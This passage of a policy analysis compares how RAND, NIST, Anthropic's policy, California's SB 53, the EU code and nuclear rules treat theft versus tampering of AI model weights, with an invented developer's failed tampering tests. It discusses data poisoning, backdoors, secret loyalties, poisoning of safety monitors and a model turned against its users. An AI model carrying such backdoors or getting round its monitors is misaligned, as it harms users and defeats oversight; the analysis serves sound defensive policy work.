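This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a type of attack, but it doesn't describe an attacker. It tells a developer that data poisoning is possible, but not whether its data filter has to stop a student or an intelligence agency. NIST also assumes that the AI systems are "moderate impact", the middle of its three grades, and that the organisation already has the matching controls. That grade may suit a system for predicting repairs, but it's probably too low for a leading developer. NIST says it will reconsider the assumption.

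### Whether integrity has anything like RAND's levels

Banerjee and Aarne claim that for integrity, no equivalent of RAND's framework "maps the threat landscape, defines security levels, or provides concrete defensive guidance". This is partly wrong, because the SL5 draft is dated about three months before their report came out.

Some concrete guidance exists, though some of it is weak. The SL5 draft tells developers how to isolate incoming data and which code to allow near the weights, and the Coalition for Secure AI's guide explains how to sign checkpoints and record the origin of data. The SL5 draft also includes poisoned inputs in its description of the threat, although it describes only the most capable attackers.

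Banerjee and Aarne are right about the levels. A company that wants to protect its weights from criminals can look up the measures RAND recommends for SL3. It has no comparable list for stopping criminals or an angry employee from poisoning a model. The SL5 draft covers how to prepare for a billion-dollar operation, which is far more than most companies could attempt. The main gap for integrity is therefore at the lower and middle levels, where most developers would have to start.

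### What the companies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations become stricter as models become more capable.

| What the model can do | Whom developers should guard against | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Not mentioned |
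| Replace rare experts in making new kinds | Well-resourced groups | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 | Includes harm from modified weights |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 | Includes modified weights and unauthorised changes by insiders |

These recommendations come closer to a threat baseline than most company promises because they describe the attackers, who at the highest threshold include executives. Anthropic also wants developers at that threshold to argue either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This would cover a secret loyalty that could lead to a catastrophe, but perhaps not one that steered government contracts to a favoured company.

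SL4 is a problematic measure because Anthropic wants it to prevent harm from modified weights as well as stolen ones, but RAND's levels cover only theft. Anthropic's policy also bases its weapons thresholds on what a model can do, not on how many people depend on it. A less capable model that writes software for half the banks in a country could be a much better target for tampering than for theft. Anthropic does have a separate threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, but it covers sabotage by the AI itself.

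Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations by itself, but its own plan for the highest threshold does address tampering. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them. The systems would look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and for training data or processes that conflict with the published document describing how its models should behave. This could catch an employee who secretly changes a dataset, if the change looks suspicious. The company treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

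Anthropic's policy used to focus more narrowly on theft. Anthropic says the original 2023 version required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and gives protection against misuse and weight theft as examples. The security plans Anthropic published in October 2024 included a section on "artifact integrity and provenance", but it was about software packages. The plans also included code reviews, which would make it harder to tamper with training code.

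Anthropic can also change which attackers its policy covers. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working under a state's influence. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic may have had good reasons, since skilled insiders are very hard to stop. But nothing prevents a company with a voluntary policy from removing an attacker from its own threat baseline, which a nuclear operator can't do.

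Nevo was more critical of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He noted that DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which wouldn't stop organised criminals or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, he wrote, did not commit to any concrete security measures for models that significantly raised the risk of chemical or biological terrorism. He was referring to version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's, which both date from early 2025 and aren't a reliable guide to the companies' current practice.

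### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. That one phrase covers both tampering and theft. A closed model's weights presumably still count as unreleased while customers are using the model, because the developer hasn't published them.

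The wording clearly covers someone who swaps a checkpoint, but it fits data poisoning less well. An attacker who posts poisoned text online does not change the weights directly. The developer's own training run does, and the developer authorised it. A court might accept this as an unauthorised modification, but a developer could reasonably write a framework that omits poisoned data.

SB 53 doesn't specify how capable the attackers are either. "Internal or external parties" could mean anyone from an intern to a foreign intelligence service. Developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, but they decide how strong the protection should be. They must also report unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, if it leads to death or injury. A developer that finds a backdoor before anyone is hurt wouldn't have to report it under that provision.

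The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 required protection against unauthorised access and misuse "including by sophisticated actors", which at least suggested how strong the attacker might be. When the governor signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to the nuclear method. Developers who sign it must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and then choose defences that meet the goal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The main difference from a nuclear threat baseline is that each company describes the attackers itself, although EU officials can examine the description.

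The code's security commitment mainly covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Tampering appears in the detailed measures, under which developers should check training data for signs of it as part of their defence against insiders. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but not for tampering, since a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm that model's customers.

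Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses tampering more directly. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. It doesn't describe the attacker. It applies to the finished system, so the company that has to comply may have bought its model from a developer and never seen the training data.

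| Document | Does it describe an attacker? | Does it cover theft? | Does it cover tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Yes, a top-priority state operation | Yes, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Yes, but its screening can't stop that attacker |
| RAND on algorithmic insights | Yes, five classes | Yes, of ideas | No |
| Nevo's proposal | Yes, the most capable states | Yes | Yes, but without checks on training data |
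| NIST's January 2026 outline | No, it starts from types of attack | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations | Yes, stronger ones as models improve | Yes, at all three thresholds in the table above | Yes, at the two higher ones |
| Google DeepMind's framework, early 2025 | Only through RAND's levels | Yes | Not through RAND's levels |
| OpenAI's framework, early 2025 | No concrete benchmark, according to Nevo | No concrete measures, according to Nevo | No concrete measures, according to Nevo |
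| California's SB 53 | Only "internal or external parties" | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes for changes to weights, unclear for poisoned data |
| EU code of practice | Each company must describe its own | Yes | Partly, through checks on training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Yes, through attacks on confidentiality | Yes, for high-risk systems |

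## Should tampering have its own baseline?

If a law covers theft and tampering in one phrase and doesn't describe who might attempt them, each developer has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. A government that wanted to make that decision itself could write the requirement in three ways.

The simplest option is a shared baseline, with one description of the attacker and one general duty to keep the model secure. The government could also write separate baselines, each with its own attacker, as US nuclear rules do. Or it could describe one attacker and set two tests, so that a developer would have to show that the attacker couldn't steal the weights and, separately, that the attacker couldn't covertly change the model.

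Under a shared baseline, a developer might never have to consider tampering. Either separate baselines or a common attacker with separate tests for theft and tampering would prevent that, and choosing between them matters less than adopting one of them.

### What the US government does with its own computers

The US government has tried both merging the two goals and keeping them separate. NIST's 2004 standard, FIPS 199, makes agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, according to how much harm the loss of each would do. In one of its examples, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The sensor readings aren't secret, but false ones could do great damage, so the managers rate them "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity. The standard allows "not applicable" only for confidentiality, so agencies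 must always rate the harm that unauthorized changes could do, even to information that anyone may read.

Two years later, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, merged the ratings again when it came to choosing controls. The overall level of a system is its highest rating:

overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

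The agency then starts from the low, moderate or high set of controls and adjusts it. The table applies this to the power plant and to two invented AI systems.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant control system | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Open-weight model that banks rely on | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Unreleased research model | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

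All three systems start from the same set of controls, although anyone may download the open-weight model and few people use the research model yet. The open-weight developer would have to justify dropping controls that only protect secrets.

NIST merged the ratings on the grounds that a failure to meet one security goal usually affects the others. This is often true of an intruder inside a company's network, who may be able to both read and change files. It's much less true of someone who posts poisoned text online and never learns a secret, or of an employee who copies the weights without changing them.

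The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for US national security computers, rejected the merger. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, has organisations keep all three ratings when they choose controls. The committee says this makes the choice more specific and leaves less to adjust afterwards. The document's tables mark which of confidentiality, integrity and availability each control protects. Under this method, the open-weight model would get strong integrity controls and few secrecy controls, and the research model would get roughly the reverse.

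CNSS also makes the same assumptions about attackers for every system. It assumes that insider threats exist, and that skilled, persistent attackers are targeting national security systems and may already be inside them. Its instruction is therefore the closest precedent for using two tests that assume the same attacker.

The instruction is a precedent for the structure only. It states each assumption about attackers in one sentence, without mentioning numbers, tools or money. Like NIST's overlays for AI, it therefore doesn't specify how capable an attacker a developer's controls have to stop.

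### How far one description of the attacker can go

The states most likely to steal a model are also the most likely to tamper with one, and both operations might begin with the same deceptive email to an engineer. This is a good reason to describe those states only once. Much of what is known about their methods is secret, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A government would have to write the description for them, and writing two would be wasteful. It might also update one after a new spying case and forget the other.

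The overlap between potential thieves and potential tamperers isn't complete, though. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages can tamper with a model without ever entering the company, but can't steal the weights that way. Executives have much more reason to tamper than to steal.

A developer could defend against both theft and tampering by every attacker on the longest possible list, but some of the controls would make little sense. To stop its chief executive from stealing the weights, for example, a company might have to deny every senior manager the power to approve a copy, even when a cloud provider needs one. The IAEA's warning against giving one imaginary attacker every extreme trait applies here. It would be better to keep one list and mark which goal each attacker threatens, much as CNSS marks its controls.

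Theft and tampering also run on different timescales. If copying out the full weights takes 18.5 days, 90 days of network logs are plenty for staff trying to stop the transfer. Those logs would not help staff find out who edited a dataset 14 months ago, before the company trained the model it now sells. A shared baseline with a single attack duration would probably be too short for tampering or needlessly long for theft.

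Although the nuclear rule's two lists have been nearly identical since 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept theft and sabotage as separate duties with different guidance, and reactors still have to defend against sabotage only. In practice, the rule now looks like a single description of the attacker with two tests, so it does not support a shared baseline that leaves out the attackers' aims.

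### Why the level can't come from theft alone

Developers tend to base their level of security on how bad it would be if someone stole the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that recommends only security level 2 for a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer reasons that the groups who would gain most from such help have modest resources and are unlikely to match a crime syndicate's ability to steal a model.

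That reasoning doesn't apply to tampering, whether or not it is right about theft, because someone who wants to plant flaws in a popular model may not want help with weapons. The likely attacker might be a state with excellent hackers, and level 2 wouldn't stop them.

The same framework recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The developer expects most of the speed-up to come from systems of models built into its workflows. The weights alone would then be less useful to a thief, which the developer treats as a reason against more costly security. But this integration is also a reason for more protection against tampering, because a model that works inside a company's research process all day is a better target for an attacker who wants to influence that research.

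This seems a better argument for separating the two goals than any difference between the attackers. Even if the same people attempted both, a developer that based its level on the harm from theft could choose the wrong level for tampering.

There is no confirmed case of a state tampering with a leading model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights either, as of December 2025. The report presumably treats the LLaMA and Mistral cases as leaks. Governments and developers have still prepared for theft because it looks feasible and would be damaging, and the same reasoning applies to tampering.

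### Whether tampering alone could cause a catastrophe

A more ambitious argument for taking tampering seriously holds that it could lead to a catastrophe even if the weights never left the building. The argument needs five premises:

1. The model is capable enough, and has enough access to the world, to do catastrophic harm if it acted against the people who rely on it.
2. Whatever prevents this is something a person can change, such as the model's safety training or a second model that monitors it.
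3. An attacker can make that change without setting off the defences against theft.
4. Nobody notices until it's too late.
5. Someone able to do this either wants the result or causes it by misjudging an attack.

The second and third premises have the most support. Researchers have poisoned a safety classifier with 32 examples, and an attacker who did the same would send nothing large out of the company. A monitor may also be an easier target than the main model, because it's smaller and fewer people study it. The problem remains even if the main model behaves well, because a developer that trusts its model will probably put fewer controls around it. An attacker who managed to undo the safety training would then have less left to defeat.

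The fourth premise is less certain. A complicated behaviour seems to take more data to teach than a simple backdoor, and later training may weaken it. An attacker could wait until the end of training to tamper with the model, but developers often keep updating it after release.

Customers can also compare models from different companies. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy models from several developers so that employees can use one model to check another's work. This should help against an insider at a single company. It would help less against poisoned web pages, because several developers may have collected the same pages.

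The fifth premise is probably the weakest. A state that removed the restraints from a rival's most powerful model couldn't be sure it would escape the harm itself, and would usually prefer to have its own copy. An attacker who instilled a secret loyalty would at least expect to benefit. A state might also intend only to slow its rival down but end up doing far more damage.

Nobody has good estimates for any of these premises, and all five have to be true. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. Even a 3% chance of catastrophe seems high enough to justify strict protection for the integrity of the most capable models, whatever their developers do about theft. This doesn't settle whether to use separate baselines or a common attacker with two tests, since a government could set a strict level under either.

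### What a second test would cost, and what it could prove

A single table could hold both baselines without listing any control twice, if each control were marked as protecting against theft, tampering or both. Suppose a developer needs 100 controls, of which 60 help against both attacks, 25 only against theft and 15 only against tampering. Separate lists would have 85 and 75 entries, or 160 in all, and an inspector might check the 60 shared controls twice. The single table would have 100 entries. A developer that publishes its weights could drop the 25 theft-only controls and keep the other 75.

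Most of the cost would come from the 15 controls that only address tampering. A shared baseline avoids this cost only if developers can meet it without those controls. The complaint about duplication is therefore fair, but the duplication is easy to fix. The rest of the complaint is about whether protecting model integrity is worth the cost.

The objection about testing is harder to answer, because no accepted test shows that a model is free of hidden behaviour. Defences against theft are easier to test, since a team can try to carry a file out of the building. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be possible, and they consider it inadequate to test only a model's answers. If a developer can't prove that its model has no hidden behaviour, a regulator might seem to have nothing to enforce.

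Nuclear regulators don't ask for that kind of proof, though. A mock attack on a reactor tests whether the guards respond well, and nobody takes a good result as evidence that no saboteur works there. Banerjee and Aarne propose similar government-led exercises for AI, in which teams from the intelligence agencies would test developers' infrastructure and private machine learning security companies would try to poison the developers' models. This division makes sense because breaking into a network and poisoning a model successfully take different skills.

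Such exercises have a statistical limit. If the defenders catch all of n independent attempts, the highest miss rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 attempts, p is about 14%, so a developer that catches all 20 could still miss about one attempt in seven. Real attackers may also use a method that the testers didn't think of. A pass would show only that a developer can catch known kinds of tampering, but that is much better than having no test.

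Developers will also fail some of these tests because the defences don't exist yet. A useful CNSS rule bars organisations from dropping a control because they can't meet it, for example for lack of resources, and requires them to record the gap so that senior officials can decide whether to accept the risk. Applied to AI, the rule would keep a data-poisoning requirement in force while researchers looked for better filters.

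### Two draft baselines

The drafts below are illustrations for this comparison, and no regulator or developer has proposed them. They are for a leading developer whose model is already widely used.

| | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A capable state's hackers in a standard operation | The same, plus outsiders who only publish text, and executives acting for themselves |
| **Starting access** | One stolen staff login, or control of one server that runs the model | No access beyond 10,000 poisoned pages that the company's crawler collects, or the right to edit one training dataset |
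| **Insiders** | One employee or contractor below executive rank | Two people, one of whom may be an executive who approves changes |
| **Duration** | 30 days from the first attempt to read the weights | 18 months, from the first poisoned page until well after release |
| **What counts as success** | A complete, usable copy outside the company's control, compressed or not | A model in use that behaves as the attacker chose, or works worse, without the responsible staff knowing why |
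| **Last moment to intervene** | Before the last part of the file leaves | Before people start relying on the model's work |
| **How to test it** | Testers try to remove a dummy file as large as the weights | Testers plant marked poison in a practice training run and try to swap a checkpoint |

The numbers are guesses that a regulator would have to replace. The reasons for the other entries are more important.

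The theft baseline counts only a complete copy as success. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who already controls a server and can read the unencrypted weights, and it assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. Under that assumption, a defender who stops a transfer at 90% has prevented most of the harm.

Blocking most of a poisoning attack may achieve much less than blocking most of a weight theft. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the filter removes 700, the remaining 300 could still be enough to create a simple backdoor. The defender also can't tell how many remain, whereas a network monitor can count the gigabytes that have left.

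The last moment to intervene is final for theft but less so for tampering, since a developer can still withdraw the altered model.

Both tests use harmless substitutes. The dummy file contains random numbers, so a mistake during the test can't leak real model weights. The testers would add their poisoned pages to the company's stored copy of its web data, not to live websites, and would train a small practice model that nobody will sell. An attack that works on a small model may not work on a large one, so the tampering test is less realistic than the theft test.

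### A developer that passes one test and fails the other

Osier is an invented developer whose model has a trillion parameters and takes up 2 terabytes. Osier limits outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights to a total of 10 megabits a second. An alarm goes off when 20 gigabytes have gone to an unfamiliar address, and staff need two days to investigate and cut the connection. Two people must approve every request to read the weights, and the company checks the released model against a signed hash every night.

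In the theft test, the testers use a software flaw on a server to get around the approval rule. They compress the dummy file to 500 gigabytes and start sending it out, which would take 4.6 days. The alarm goes off after 4.4 hours, and staff cut the connection 48 hours later. By then 236 gigabytes, or 47% of the compressed file, have left, and Osier passes.

The testers then make four attempts at tampering.

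They add 10,000 poisoned pages to the web data. Osier's filter catches 94.5% of them, about the same share that open filters caught when researchers tested them on planted comments, and the other 550 get through. The practice model learns to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and Osier's staff don't notice because none of their tests contains the phrase.

Next, an engineer working with the testers adds 600 poisoned conversations to a post-training dataset. Osier's two-person rule covers reading the weights but not editing data, so nobody reviews the change.

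For the third attempt, a research director plays the disloyal executive. She asks for permission to use a dataset with no record of where it came from, and says the project is urgent. The person who must approve the request reports to her, and agrees within an hour.

Finally, the testers replace the released model with an altered copy. The nightly hash check detects the swap, and Osier restores the original the next morning.

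Osier stops one of four attempts and fails. Its limit on outgoing data is irrelevant to all four. The hash check is a real integrity control, and under a shared baseline it might have been enough to hide the problem. An inspector who asked whether Osier protected its model against theft and modification would have found a data limit, a two-person rule, an alarm and a signed hash, and could reasonably have approved the plan.

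Separate baselines and a common attacker with two tests would both have exposed the failure, so this example doesn't help choose between them. Separate baselines might be easier to revise, since research on poisoning moves faster than research on theft. A common attacker would be easier to keep consistent and take less work to maintain.

Two of Osier's three failures are fairly easy to address. It can require a second person to review changes to training data, and it can have someone outside the director's chain of command approve exceptions. Neither measure is certain to work, but both would make the attacks harder. The third failure, which involves web data, is more difficult to address.

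### Where the nuclear model gives no help

Defences at a nuclear site depend on the timing of what happens after an intruder crosses the fence. An attacker who poisons public web pages never enters any system the developer owns. The developer can't secure other people's websites, so it can only filter the data it collects from them.

A regulator could try to treat poisoned pages as a nuclear regulator treats the number of attackers, by stating how many the developer must be able to handle. If N is the number of poisoned pages that reach the filter and k is the number that the attack needs, the filter passes the test only if

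miss rate < k ÷ N.

With k = 250, Osier's filter would have to miss less than 2.5% of 10,000 pages, or less than 0.25% of 100,000. But nobody knows k for a model of Osier's size or for a more complicated behaviour. There is also no obvious value for N, because pages cost so little to publish. Nuclear regulators have some natural limit on the number of armed attackers, since each extra one has to be recruited, trained and smuggled to the site.

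The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also exempts nuclear operators from defending against "Enemies of the State", on the assumption that a private company shouldn't have to fight a foreign state. For AI, the same exemption would exclude the most likely tamperers from the baseline. Without it, a company might have to defeat an intelligence service, which may be impossible.

The Commission expects guards to keep resisting attackers who exceed the baseline, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness", so that a force twice as strong would still face some delay. Data filters may lose effectiveness more abruptly, since an attack like Phantom Transfer can get nearly all of its poisoned data through. A developer that expects its filter to fail has to limit what a compromised model could do, for instance by monitoring its actions and restricting it to narrow tasks, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

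The nuclear approach also fits executives poorly, because nuclear operators write their own security plans. If an AI company did the same, the people responsible for the plan might include the executive it's supposed to stop. Someone that executive can't fire, such as an outside inspector, would have to write that part of the plan and run the test.
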